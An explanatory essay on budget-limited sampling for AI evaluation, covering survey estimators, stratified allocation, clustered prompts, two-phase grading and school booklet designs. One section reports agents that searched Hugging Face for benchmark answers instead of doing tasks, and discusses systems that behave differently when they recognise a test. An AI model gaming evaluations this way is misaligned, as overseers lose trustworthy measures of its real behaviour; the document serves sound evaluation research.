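# Sampling designs for AI evaluation on a limited budget, and what happens when the system responds to its tests

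## Why evaluators sample, and what a sampling design is

AI evaluators give a system a set of tasks, score the results, and treat the score as evidence of how the system will do on similar work. A benchmark is a standard set of such tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks now test agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, such as reading files, running commands and revising what failed. Each step takes at least one call to the model, and one task can take dozens of steps. Evaluators who cannot pay to run every task run some of them and infer the results for the rest. Survey statisticians and school-testing agencies have had the same problem for most of a century, and AI evaluators borrow their methods.

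Running agent benchmarks can be expensive. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, notes that this paid for only one run per configuration. Ndzomga also reports that one pass over the leaderboard's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, cost a median of $163. A single task cost from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and on the scaffold, the software that manages a model's tools, memory and retries. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, report that at June 2026 prices, one pass of a frontier model cost $715 to $935 over the full 500-task SWE-bench Verified, and up to $2,270 over a related benchmark with images. The SWE-bench Verified figures are lower per task than the leaderboard's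 median, but a team tuning an agent may repeat the pass dozens of times.

Human grading can cost more than the computing. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals compare AI work with human work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Each model produced three outputs per task and three people graded each output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model, which took over an hour each on average. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,069 judgments from practising lawyers on 30 legal tasks and valued the lawyers' time, much of it donated, at about $48,500.

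### The vocabulary, on a pool of four tasks

Suppose an evaluator has four agent tasks, A, B, C and D, but money to run only two. Each task is an item, the four together are the item pool, and the two that the evaluator runs are the sample. Unknown to the evaluator, the agent would solve A, B and C and fail D, so its true score on the pool is 0.75.

A sampling design is a rule that assigns every possible subset of the pool a probability of being selected. A pool of four tasks contains six possible pairs, and a simple random sample of two tasks is equally likely to be any of them, so each pair has a probability of one sixth. Each task is in three of the six pairs, so its inclusion probability, the chance that it is in the sample, is one half.

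An estimator is a rule for estimating the pool's score from the observed outcomes. The obvious one is the plain average, which here gives 0.5 for the three pairs that contain D and 1.0 for the other three. No single pair gives the pool's true score of 0.75, but the estimates average 0.75 over all six pairs. Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the true score, so here it is zero. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, here 0.0625. Mean squared error is the average squared distance of the estimates from the true score, and it always equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

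Now suppose D is the expensive task, and the evaluator skips it and draws two from A, B and C. The estimate is always 1.0, so it has no variance but a bias of 0.25, and its mean squared error is 0.0625, the same as the random draw's. With money for three tasks, the random draw's error falls to about 0.021, while the error from skipping D stays at 0.0625. Nothing in the results would reveal the mistake, since every sample scores 1.0. This is why survey theory requires that every item have some chance of selection, a condition that Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, call design positivity.

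The chances need not be equal. The evaluator might always run D, on a hunch that it differs from the rest, and pick one of the other three at random. D then has inclusion probability 1 and the others one third each. A plain average now gives 0.5 every time, which is too low because D counts for half the sample and only a quarter of the pool. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Dagdoug and Haziza set out, corrects for this. It divides each observed outcome by that item's inclusion probability, adds up the results and divides by the size of the pool:

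estimate = (1/N) × Σ (yₖ / πₖ), summed over the items k in the sample

Here N is the number of items in the pool, yₖ is the outcome on item k, and πₖ is its inclusion probability. In the example, the formula gives (0/1 + 1/(1/3)) / 4 = 0.75, whichever of the three easy tasks is drawn.

| Design | Estimator | Possible estimates | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of the four | plain average | 0.5 or 1.0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
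| Two of A, B and C | plain average | 1.0 | +0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| D, plus one of A, B and C | plain average | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| D, plus one of A, B and C | Horvitz–Thompson | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect result in the last row depends on the hunch being right. Suppose the agent fails A and solves D instead. The same design and estimator then give 0.25 or 1.0. The estimates still average 0.75 over repeated draws, so the estimator remains unbiased, but the variance is 0.125, twice that of simple random sampling. Precision therefore depends on how well the evaluator guesses which items resemble each other, but even a bad guess causes no bias as long as the evaluator knows the inclusion probabilities and uses them.

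### Systems, items and repeated runs

Evaluations usually compare several systems, and a language model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Complete results would therefore form a three-dimensional table of systems, items and repeated runs. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) filled in every cell for 16 models, 99 programming problems and five runs of each, under two prompt wordings. Most evaluators can afford to fill in only some of the cells. Kapoor and colleagues tested many models on many benchmarks without repeating any runs, while Patwardhan and colleagues used fewer tasks and collected three outputs on each.

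For one system, the trade between items and runs has a simple formula. If an evaluator draws N items from a large population and runs each one R times, the variance of the average score is

variance = (1/N) × (σ² + μ/R)

where σ² measures how much the chance of success differs from item to item, and μ is the average run-to-run noise within an item. More runs shrink only the second term. More items shrink both. In the data of Zhou and colleagues the second term is small to begin with, because on about 80% of problems a model passed all five runs or failed all five. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval (a range built to contain the true score in, say, 95% of possible samples) by only 14%. They ran the models at a setting that keeps random variation fairly low, so repeats could buy more elsewhere.

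If the budget limits only the number of runs, the best way to estimate an average is to use each run on a new item. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) derives the same rule for agents that face reworded variants of a coding task. The rule assumes that new items are free, but good ones rarely are, because someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, on their benchmark, repetition becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a model answer.

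Repeated runs also show how much a system's results vary on the same task, which new tasks cannot show. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, take 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives the exact score, but an evaluator who runs each task only once cannot know that they agree. With a budget of 1,100 outputs, they run every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time, and use the disagreements within those pairs to bound the error.

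Prompt wording can add a fourth dimension to the table. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides a budget of model calls among items, prompt variants and repeats. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, items accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the first calls go to new items, and the remaining calls go to new wordings once the items run out.

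### Three aims that need different designs

Which cells to fill depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference and means little until the evaluator states what it is an inference about. This applies even to a plain average. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all 495 runs of a model as independent gives a confidence interval about half as wide as it should be for estimating performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for estimating performance on the 99 problems tested.

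Estimating the average over a chosen pool means giving every item its proper weight, including items that don't distinguish between agents. Task A still counts for a quarter of each agent's score even if every agent solves it.

A is useless for ranking, because an item that every system passes or every system fails doesn't help to order them, so the evaluator can drop it. Ndzomga keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, which preserves the order of agents much better than it preserves their scores. Giving every system the same items also helps, because an unusually hard sample then lowers all their scores. But reproducing the order on a full benchmark is easier than showing that the order is real. In the 16-model comparison by Zhou and colleagues, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were too close to separate, even with 99 problems and five runs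 of each. A subset that reproduced that leaderboard could therefore reproduce an order that was partly due to chance.

Rare failures need a different design. Jo and Wilson give the example of an algorithm that screens for a rare disease, where accuracy misleads because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones. If one patient in a thousand has the disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 99.9% of the time but never detects the disease. The same problem arises with an AI system that does something dangerous on one prompt in a thousand. A random sample of 100 prompts will miss every such prompt about 90% of the time, and catching one would hardly change the average score. An evaluator looking for failures should over-sample the places where they seem likely, as in the design that always runs D. If the inclusion probabilities are known, the evaluator can still estimate how common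 the failures are. An evaluator who only wants to find one failure can search in whatever way works best, but if that search finds nothing, it can't be used to estimate how many failures remain.

### The fixed-response assumption

The four-task example assumes that, before the evaluator drew any tasks, it was already settled that the agent would solve A, B and C and fail D. Survey statisticians routinely make the same kind of assumption. In the standard framework that Dagdoug and Haziza describe, the values in the population are fixed and only the draw is random. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) applies this framework to AI and also treats the dataset as static.

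The fixed-response assumption is that an item's outcome does not depend on which items the evaluator draws or on whether the item serves as a test. A housing survey satisfies it well enough, because a flat has three rooms whether or not the statistics office picks it. A program that has no information about the draw also satisfies it.

Random variation between runs does not violate the assumption. Cheng and colleagues specify the tasks, model version, settings and random seeds in advance, so every planned run has a definite outcome even if nobody carries it out. Their confidence interval then holds for any fixed table of outcomes, however much the outcomes vary, but it is not guaranteed to hold if the table changes with the draw. If the agent solves D only when it takes D for a test, it scores 1.0 on the pool in testing and 0.75 in real use, and running all four tasks does not remove the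 difference.

### Who is adapting?

Evaluation researchers use the word "adaptive" for things that different parties do, and the differences matter for this assumption.

In an adaptive design, the evaluator chooses later items based on earlier answers, for instance by running more tasks like D after the agent fails D. Some standardised school tests work this way, using item response theory, a family of models that predict success on an item from the test taker's ability and the item's properties. Evaluators can also adapt within a single run. Shi and colleagues stop an agent partway through a task once a classifier predicts the outcome with enough confidence, which saved 13% to 26% of the steps on three benchmarks but led to some wrong predictions. Choosing items adaptively changes their inclusion probabilities but not the outcomes. The evaluator still has to adjust the statistics. Cheng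 and colleagues choose all their repeats before seeing any result, and note that choosing them afterwards would need a separate proof.

A model adapts when it recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use, whether or not the model mentions it or acts on it. Kapoor and colleagues found something close to this in their logs. Some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, and looked up the answer instead of doing the task. Those agents had evidently connected the task with a benchmark, but the logs don't show how they would have handled the same request from a customer.

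A developer adapts by changing the system after learning the items, and this can happen in good faith. A team that runs the same benchmark dozens of times while it adjusts prompts, scaffolds and model variants will keep the changes that raise the score, and some of those changes will help only on these items. The outcome on task A then depends on whether A was used as a test last month.

A system is responsive if its behaviour on an item depends on whether the system or its developer classifies the item as a test. Responsive systems violate the fixed-response assumption, but an adaptive design alone does not.

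## Survey theory: what random selection guarantees

Under the fixed-response assumption, an evaluator can work out how accurate a sample is without knowing anything about how the system works. Statisticians took some time to accept this. According to Brewer's history of survey sampling, the International Statistical Institute in 1925 endorsed both random selection and purposive selection, in which experts pick units that together resemble the whole population.

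The Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani soon tested purposive selection on a large scale. The original sheets of the 1921 census were due to be destroyed, and the two wanted to keep a sample of about 15%. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the sample matched all of Italy on seven averages, including the birth rate. On other characteristics, the sample often matched the country poorly.

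*On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) used this case to argue for random selection. An estimate from the 29 districts is reliable only if the other characteristics depend on the matched ones as assumed, and nobody can check that without surveying much of the country. Neyman allowed that purposive selection might still give perfect results, but only through "the uncontrollable intuition of the investigator and good luck". An AI evaluator who hand-picks 100 tasks to match a benchmark's mix of topics and average difficulty takes the same risk.

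### Why a random draw is unbiased

The proof takes a few lines. Count a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, and let Iₖ be 1 if the draw includes item k and 0 if it doesn't. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate then becomes a sum over the whole pool:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ (Iₖ × yₖ / πₖ)

The outcomes yₖ are fixed, and so are the inclusion probabilities πₖ, because the evaluator set them. Only Iₖ varies from one draw to the next. Its average over all possible draws is πₖ by definition, so the πₖ cancels and each term averages to yₖ. The estimate therefore averages to the pool's true score.

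The argument doesn't depend on a model of the system, so it holds whether failures are rare or common, scattered or concentrated in one part of the pool. In a simple random sample of n items, every πₖ is n/N and the formula reduces to the plain average.

Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, set out the general method for unequal probabilities and discussed how to choose the probabilities using something the statistician already knows about every unit. An item's weight is 1/πₖ, where πₖ is its probability of selection. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, write that this weight is usually interpreted as the number of units in the population that the item represents. For example, a prompt with a one-in-fifty chance of selection represents fifty prompts.

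When an item has a large weight, a single failure can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose a prompt in a pool of 10,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection. If the draw includes it and the system fails it, that failure counts as a thousand and adds 10 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. The estimator is still unbiased, because the draw nearly always misses this prompt, and the slight underestimates that result balance the rare large overestimate. But an evaluator should give small probabilities only to items the system seems unlikely to fail.

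The method fails if any item has zero probability of being selected, as task D did when the evaluator skipped it. The evaluator then sees the same data whether that item would pass or fail, so no formula can give an estimate that is right on average in both cases.

### How far one sample can miss

Unbiasedness describes the average over many draws, and an evaluator makes only one, so the variance matters too. For a simple random sample it is

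variance = (1 − n/N) × S²/n

where S² is the variance of the outcomes in the pool, calculated with N − 1 in the denominator. If a proportion p of the items fail, S² is very nearly p(1 − p). The factor 1 − n/N is the finite-population correction, which reaches zero when the evaluator runs everything. In the four-task example S² is 0.25, and the formula gives 0.0625 for two tasks and 0.021 for three, as before.

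Suppose a model would fail on 890 of the 10,000 prompts in a pool, a rate of 8.9%, and the evaluator has the budget to run 400. Ignoring the finite-population correction, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is √(0.089 × 0.911 / 400), or 1.42 percentage points. The correction would lower it to 1.40. For a pool of a million prompts with the same failure rate, the standard error with the correction would be 1.42, so precision depends on how many prompts the evaluator runs and hardly at all on what fraction of the pool they are.

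The evaluator doesn't know S², but can estimate it from the sample and use it to give the result a margin of error. Neyman called a sampling method representative only if it lets the statistician say how often such margins will fail to contain the true value, whatever the unknown properties of the population. In practice, the margins rely on an approximation that works well for large samples but badly when the sample contains only a handful of failures. The result itself is unbiased even when the approximation is poor.

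### Strata and Neyman allocation

Evaluators usually know something about their prompts before they run them. Suppose they can sort the 10,000 prompts into 7,000 low-risk, 2,500 medium-risk and 500 high-risk ones, with true failure rates of 2%, 20% and 50%. In a stratified sample, they draw separately from each of these groups, or strata, calculate a failure rate for each, and average the three rates, weighting each by the size of its stratum.

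An item's inclusion probability is then the number drawn from its stratum divided by the stratum's size, so this is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator again. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, prove that it is unbiased for any strata and any division of the budget, as long as every stratum gets at least one item. Badly chosen strata, like a wrong hunch about task D, only reduce precision. But skipping a stratum causes bias. Without the 500 high-risk prompts, for example, the estimates would average 6.7% instead of 8.9%.

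Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give the variance for a stratified sample:

variance = (1/N²) × Σ (Nₕ²/nₕ) × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) × Sₕ²

Here Nₕ is the size of stratum h, nₕ is the number of items drawn from it, and Sₕ is the standard deviation of the outcomes within it. The formula has no term for differences between strata. In the example, the outcomes have a total variance of 0.0811, of which 0.0149 comes from differences between strata and 0.0662 from differences within them. Proportional allocation splits the 400 runs by stratum size into 280, 100 and 20, which removes the between-strata part of the variance and lowers the standard error to 1.29 points.

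Changing how the items are divided among the strata lowers the variance further. Morikawa and colleagues show that the part of the variance that depends on the allocation is proportional to Σ wₕ²/nₕ, where wₕ = Nₕ × Sₕ, and that adding one item to stratum h reduces this sum by wₕ²/(nₕ(nₕ + 1)). As long as this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, the evaluator can lower the variance by moving an item from the second to the first. Under proportional allocation, one extra high-risk prompt lowers the variance about twelve times as much as one extra low-risk prompt. Moving items stops lowering the variance when wₕ/nₕ is about the same in every stratum, which means that nₕ is proportional to Nₕ × Sₕ.

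This rule is called Neyman allocation. Neyman derived it by splitting the variance into three terms, only one of which depends on the allocation, and showing that this term is zero when the sample sizes follow the rule. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.14, 0.40 and 0.50, so the products of stratum size and standard deviation are 980, 1,000 and 250. Of the 400 runs, 176 go to low-risk prompts, 179 to medium-risk prompts and 45 to high-risk prompts.

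| Design | Low-risk | Medium-risk | High-risk | Standard error (points) | Simple random sample with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 280 | about 100 | about 20 | 1.42 | 400 |
| Proportional allocation | 280 | 100 | 20 | 1.29 | 490 |
| Neyman allocation | 176 | 179 | 45 | 1.115 | 652 |
| Most runs on high-risk prompts | 50 | 50 | 300 | 1.99 | 206 |

The last row shows a plausible mistake. The evaluator expects failures among the high-risk prompts and spends 300 runs there. This will find many failures, but these prompts are only 5% of the pool, and the other 95% get too few runs for an accurate average. The result is as imprecise as a simple random sample of about 206. Neyman warned in 1934 that a wrong adjustment can be worse than proportional allocation. He recommended proportional allocation for surveys whose later uses nobody could foresee,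 since the best allocation for one quantity may be a poor one for another.

When runs differ in cost, the evaluator compares the reduction in variance per unit of money. If a run in stratum h costs cₕ, the best nₕ becomes proportional to Nₕ × Sₕ / √cₕ, so an expensive stratum still gets runs, but fewer than its size and variability alone would justify. Suppose that a high-risk prompt needs an expert grader and costs 16 units, while the others cost 1. The division into 176, 179 and 45 then costs 1,075 units. The square-root rule spends almost the same amount, 1,067 units, on 354, 361 and 22 prompts, and the standard error falls from 1.115 to 0.91 points.

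All this assumes the evaluator knows the standard deviations in advance. For his survey of Polish workers, Neyman used a preliminary sample of 235 census districts to measure the variation within strata. A small pilot can mislead, because ten low-risk prompts with a failure rate of 2% will show no failures about 82% of the time. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the low-risk prompts, which make up 70% of the pool, would get no further runs. For this reason, Liu and colleagues add a constant to their estimates of the variation, which they base on a smaller model's answers instead of a pilot.

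### Prompts that share a template

Evaluators often write prompts in batches from a template, changing a name, a number or a file path. A model that fails one of these prompts will probably fail the others, so evaluators learn less from ten prompts that share a template than from ten unrelated ones.

Suppose the evaluator draws some templates at random and runs m prompts from each. Call the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same template ρ. The variance of the sum of m such outcomes is m × S² from the separate prompts plus m(m − 1) × ρ × S² from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

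(S²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The second factor is the design effect, which is the variance of the clustered sample relative to that of a simple random sample with the same number of prompts. The table shows its effect on 400 runs at a failure rate of 8.9%, assuming a correlation of 0.3.

| Templates × prompts from each | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent prompts | Standard error (points) |
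|---|---|---|---|
| 400 × 1 | 1.0 | 400 | 1.42 |
| 100 × 4 | 1.9 | 211 | 1.96 |
| 40 × 10 | 3.7 | 108 | 2.74 |
| 10 × 40 | 12.7 | 31 | 5.07 |

Writing more prompts from the same templates soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.3, prompts from 40 templates are equivalent to at most 40/0.3, or about 133, independent prompts, however many variants the evaluator runs. Even with a correlation of 0.05, 400 prompts in 40 batches of ten are equivalent to only 276 independent prompts.

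If the evaluator draws equal-sized batches at random, the estimate stays unbiased, but the ordinary formula gives the wrong margin of error because it treats all 400 outcomes as separate evidence. If the evaluator instead draws prompts one at a time from the full list and wants only the average over that list, the simple random sampling formula is correct, however similar the prompts are. The design effect applies when the evaluator draws whole batches or wants to generalise to tasks for which nobody has yet written a template.

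Neyman faced the same difficulty with the Polish census. The records were bundled by small district, and drawing individual people from 32 million was impractical. He instead drew 1,621 of the 123,383 districts, and advised keeping such groups as small as possible. He compared the choice to that of a gambler with £100 to bet at even odds. The gambler will either double the money or lose it all on a single bet, but will almost certainly finish within £20 of the starting amount after a hundred bets of £1.

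Similarity within groups helps when the evaluator samples every group, as in stratified sampling, because a few items represent the rest of their group, but it hurts when the evaluator samples only some groups, because extra items from a group repeat what the first one showed. An evaluator with 400 runs and 400 templates should therefore run one prompt from each template.

The drawback is that one prompt per template gives no information about ρ. Jo and Wilson describe a benchmark item as the result of drawing a question and then a phrasing of it, and point out that benchmarks usually include only one phrasing per question. Results from such a benchmark can't show how much a score would change if the questions were worded differently.

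### A cheap measurement on many items, a costly one on few

A language model can grade thousands of answers for a small fraction of what experts would charge, but it makes mistakes. In two-phase sampling, the evaluator takes a cheap measurement, such as the model's grade, on a large random sample and a costly one, such as an expert's grade, on a random subset of that sample. The estimate is the average of the cheap measurements over the full sample plus a correction, which is the average of the costly measurement minus the cheap one over the subset.

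If a model grader grades the answers to all of the same 10,000 prompts, misses 400 of the 890 failures and raises no false alarms, it reports a failure rate of 4.9%. Human graders then check 400 answers drawn at random and find, on average, 16 failures that the model grader missed, or 4% of the sample. Adding the percentage missed in the sample to the 4.9% gives an estimate that averages the true rate of 8.9%. Its standard error is 0.98 percentage points, compared with 1.42 for an estimate from the 400 human grades alone.

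If the evaluator can afford the cheap grader on only n₁ prompts, of which n₂ also get human grades, the variance is approximately

S²/n₁ + D² × (1/n₂ − 1/n₁)

where D² is the variance of the differences between human and model grades. With 2,000 cheap grades and 400 human ones, the standard error in the example is about 1.08 points. Most of the benefit is already there.

The correction removes the cheap grader's bias however bad the grader is, because the human-graded part is a random sample. The gain in precision, however, depends on the grader's accuracy. A grader that is wrong on 15% of the prompts, with errors split evenly between false alarms and missed failures, would give a standard error of 1.94 points, which is worse than ignoring the grader. That error rate is high for these prompts, since a grader that passed every answer would be wrong on only 8.9% of them. The evaluator can limit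 the loss of precision by giving the cheap grades less weight when they agree poorly with the human ones.

Evaluators can also use a cheap measurement to decide where to make expensive ones. Liu and colleagues have a smaller model answer every question in the pool ten times, and sort the questions into five strata by how much its answers disagree in meaning. They then pay to label a few questions from each stratum. If the smaller model's disagreement is a poor guide to where the larger model fails, the estimate is less precise, but it is still unbiased because it uses only the labels.

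### Random selection against the worst case

The minimax argument for random selection compares its worst case with that of a careful choice by an evaluator who knows the tasks well. Suppose an agent would fail two of the four tasks in the earlier example, and the evaluator can run two. If the evaluator always runs A and B, the agent might fail both, or pass both because the failures are C and D. The estimate is then 0 or 1.0 when the truth is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. A random pair gives that error one time in three and is exactly right otherwise, so its mean squared error is 0.083 wherever the two failures are.

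The same reasoning works for a pool of any size. Any design that draws n items and uses their plain average as the estimator has a mean squared error for each way of arranging the same outcomes among the items. The worst of these errors is at least as large as their average. Averaging over all arrangements is the same as shuffling the outcomes before the draw, which has the same effect as drawing at random, so that average is the error of a simple random sample. Since a simple random sample has the same error under every arrangement, no other such design can have a smaller worst case.

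Statisticians describe this as a game between the Statistician, who chooses the design, and Nature, who arranges the outcomes. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit a player who always makes the same move, but not one who chooses at random. *Minimax efficient random experimental design strategies with application to model robust design* cites the textbook by David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick, among others, for the principle that a randomised strategy often has a better worst case than the best fixed one.

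Wu (1981), in *On the Robustness and Efficiency of Some Randomized Designs*, applied the idea to experiments that randomly assign treatments to units. He showed that several standard randomised designs protect against errors in the experimenter's model. *Experimental Design For Causal Inference Through An Optimization Lens* (2024) explains that his result requires the set of possible outcomes to stay the same when the units are relabelled, which means the experimenter has no information that distinguishes one unit from another. The argument for simple random sampling weakens when the evaluator has such information, which is why stratifying makes sense.

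Stratifying on useless information can increase the error, though. Suppose the evaluator pairs A with B and C with D, and draws one task from each pair. If each pair contains one failure, the mean squared error is 0.125, against 0.083 for an unrestricted random pair. Hull (2026) proves a similar result for experiments in *Optimal Experimental Design and Estimation when Potential Outcomes are Bounded*, showing that randomising within pairs can double the worst-case mean squared error. Hull adds that this is probably too pessimistic in practice, because experimenters usually pair units that they have reason to think are alike. With a few large strata and proportional allocation, as in the 10,000-prompt example, any increase in error is negligible.

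Choosing a method only by its worst case can also lead to odd estimates. Hull describes a 1982 result by Hodges and Lehmann. If all outcomes lie in a known range, the smallest worst-case error over every possible design and estimator comes from a simple random sample with its average pulled towards the middle of the range. For 400 pass-or-fail prompts from a large pool, this amounts to adding ten imaginary passes and ten imaginary failures. The plain average has its largest standard error, 2.5 points, at a failure rate of 50%, and the adjustment lowers the worst case to 2.38. But few evaluators would accept the adjustment, because it makes the typical error 2.38 points at every failure rate, including 8.9%, where the plain average has a standard error of 1.42.

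*Optimal A Priori Balance in the Design of Controlled Experiments* (2013) also sets out the Bayesian alternative. A statistician who can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes can calculate which single choice has the smallest expected error. Randomising can't improve on that choice, because a random design is a mixture of fixed choices and can't do better on average than the best of them. But a fixed choice loses the guarantee of unbiasedness. Whether to randomise therefore depends on how far the evaluator trusts those probabilities, and anyone who does not share them has little reason to accept the estimate.

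The minimax results assume that Nature arranges the outcomes without seeing the draw. Hull notes that the worst case stays the same even if the outcomes are random and related to each other in any way. But an opponent who saw the draw first could have the agent pass the two chosen tasks and fail the other two, and the estimate would be 1.0 whichever of the six possible pairs was drawn.

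## The record of large-scale testing: matrix sampling and rotated booklets

School surveys sample questions as well as pupils. A ministry that wants to know how well a country's 13-year-olds read needs more questions than a child can answer in one sitting, but it doesn't need a score for each child. Frey, Hartig and Rupp (2009), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Booklet Designs in Large-Scale Assessments*, give this as the reason most large surveys spread their questions over several booklets. In matrix sampling, each pupil answers only some of the questions, and the pupils together cover all of them.

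Jewsbury (2026), in *Group-Level Inference with Micro-Assessments*, traces the method to a 1962 paper by Frederic Lord on estimating a population's typical scores, or norms, by sampling test questions. A group's average score contains error because the survey tests only some pupils and because each pupil answers only some questions. A longer test reduces only the second kind of error.

Existing sampling theory is enough to estimate a plain average from this design. The survey samples cells from a table with a row for each pupil in the population and a column for each question. If it draws pupils at random and assigns questions at random, every cell has a known inclusion probability. Suppose 1,000 pupils each answer ten of 100 questions. Each question then gets about 100 answers, and the average of all 10,000 answers is an unbiased estimate of the average score the whole population would get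 on the full test.

The oldest continuing survey of this kind in the United States is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), run by the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). According to NCES's *National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP)* (2017), covering a subject typically takes several hundred questions, but each pupil usually works for only 50 minutes on paper or 60 on a computer. About 139,000 fourth-graders took part in the 2015 reading assessment. NAEP first used its present type of design in 1984. According to NAGB, the survey's governing board, the change was so large that nobody was sure scores could still be compared with earlier ones, so NAEP kept a smaller version of the old survey running alongside. PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, also uses matrix sampling. Jewsbury puts the testing time in such surveys at one to two hours.

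### Balanced booklets

A survey usually groups its questions into blocks and puts a few blocks in each booklet. In a balanced incomplete block design, every booklet has the same number of blocks, every block is in the same number of booklets, and every pair of blocks appears together equally often. It is "incomplete" because no booklet contains all the blocks. Call the number of blocks v, the number of booklets b, the number of blocks in a booklet k, the number of booklets that contain a given block r, and the number that contain a given pair λ. Any such design obeys two counting rules:

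bk = vr

λ(v − 1) = r(k − 1)

Each side of the first rule is the total number of places in all the booklets, added up by booklet on one side and by block on the other. The second rule comes from looking at a single block. It appears in r booklets, each with k − 1 other places, and each of the other v − 1 blocks must fill λ of those places.

NCES's *Example of a BIB Design* has five blocks in ten booklets of two. Each block is in four booklets and meets every other block once, so the rules give 20 = 20 and 4 = 4. With booklets of three blocks, seven blocks need only seven booklets:

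| Booklet | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D |
| 2 | B | C | E |
| 3 | C | D | F |
| 4 | D | E | G |
| 5 | E | F | A |
| 6 | F | G | B |
| 7 | G | A | C |

Here b = v = 7, k = r = 3 and λ = 1, so both rules hold (21 = 21 and 6 = 6). Each pupil answers three-sevenths of the questions, and one pupil in seven answers both blocks in any given pair. These pairings let researchers estimate how performance on one block correlates with performance on another, which they could not do if each pupil answered only one block.

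Position matters too, because pupils tire and run out of time. Each row of the table is the row above moved on by one letter, so every block comes first once, second once and third once. A block-and-booklet plan that balances positions as well as pairs is called a Youden rectangle, and NCES uses the same idea to decide how to bundle booklets for delivery. But the table doesn't balance order within a pair. A always comes before B, so the design can't be used to test whether answering A first helps pupils with B. Adding a copy of each booklet with its blocks in reverse order would fix that, but would bring the total to fourteen booklets.

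Seven is a convenient number of blocks. With eight blocks in booklets of three, the second rule becomes 7λ = 2r and the first becomes 3b = 8r. The smallest whole numbers that satisfy both are λ = 6, r = 21 and b = 56, so the survey would have to print every possible set of three blocks. Thirteen blocks work better. *Sample Block Design* shows a plan for them with 26 booklets of three, in which each pair of blocks appears together once and each block appears twice in each position. When no convenient plan exists, a survey can accept partial balance. NCES's *Example of a Partially Balanced Incomplete Block (pBIB) Design* has 16 booklets and keeps the positions balanced, but it doesn't require every pair of blocks to appear together equally often.

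The last step is to hand the booklets out in rotation, which NAEP calls spiralling. Pupils who sit side by side usually get different booklets, and each school gets roughly the same mix. If all the pupils in a school took the same booklet, a difference in results between two booklets might only reflect a difference between schools.

### Group averages without individual scores

Pupils with different booklets answer different questions, so their percentages of right answers are not directly comparable. Surveys deal with this through item response theory. In the two-parameter model, the probability that a pupil of ability θ answers an item correctly is

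P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.7a(θ − d)))

where d is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates weaker pupils from stronger ones. (The 1.7 is a conventional scaling constant.) A pupil whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. If the pupil's ability is one unit higher, the chance is 85% when a = 1 and 70% when a = 0.5. The model also assumes that, given a pupil's ability, the answer to one item has no bearing on the answer to another.

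A group average can be estimated from very few answers per pupil, even when those answers reveal almost nothing about each pupil. Suppose abilities in a population have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each pupil answers one item with d = 0 and a = 1. A right answer raises the best estimate of that pupil's ability to about 0.56, but the standard deviation of the uncertainty around that estimate only falls from 1 to 0.83.

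Suppose 64% of a large group get the item right. If the statistician scores each pupil in this way and averages the scores, the estimate of the group's average ability is 0.16. That is far too low, because with so little evidence each score stays close to the assumed average of 0. Marginal maximum likelihood skips the individual scores and finds the population average that would make 64% right answers most likely, allowing for the spread of abilities. This gives 0.5.

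This answer assumed the spread was known. A group with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2 would also get 64% right. To tell the two groups apart, the survey has to use items of different difficulty, because the success rate of the group with the larger spread falls more slowly as the items get harder.

### How short a test can be

Jewsbury, who works at the language-learning company Duolingo, derives a formula for how precise such a group average is. If n test takers each answer L items drawn at random from a large pool, then

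standard error ≈ √((σ² + 1/(L × I)) / n)

where σ is the standard deviation of ability in the population and I is the average information in one answer. The formula has the same shape as the earlier one for items and repeated runs, with test takers in place of items and items in place of runs. However long the test, the standard error can never fall below σ/√n.

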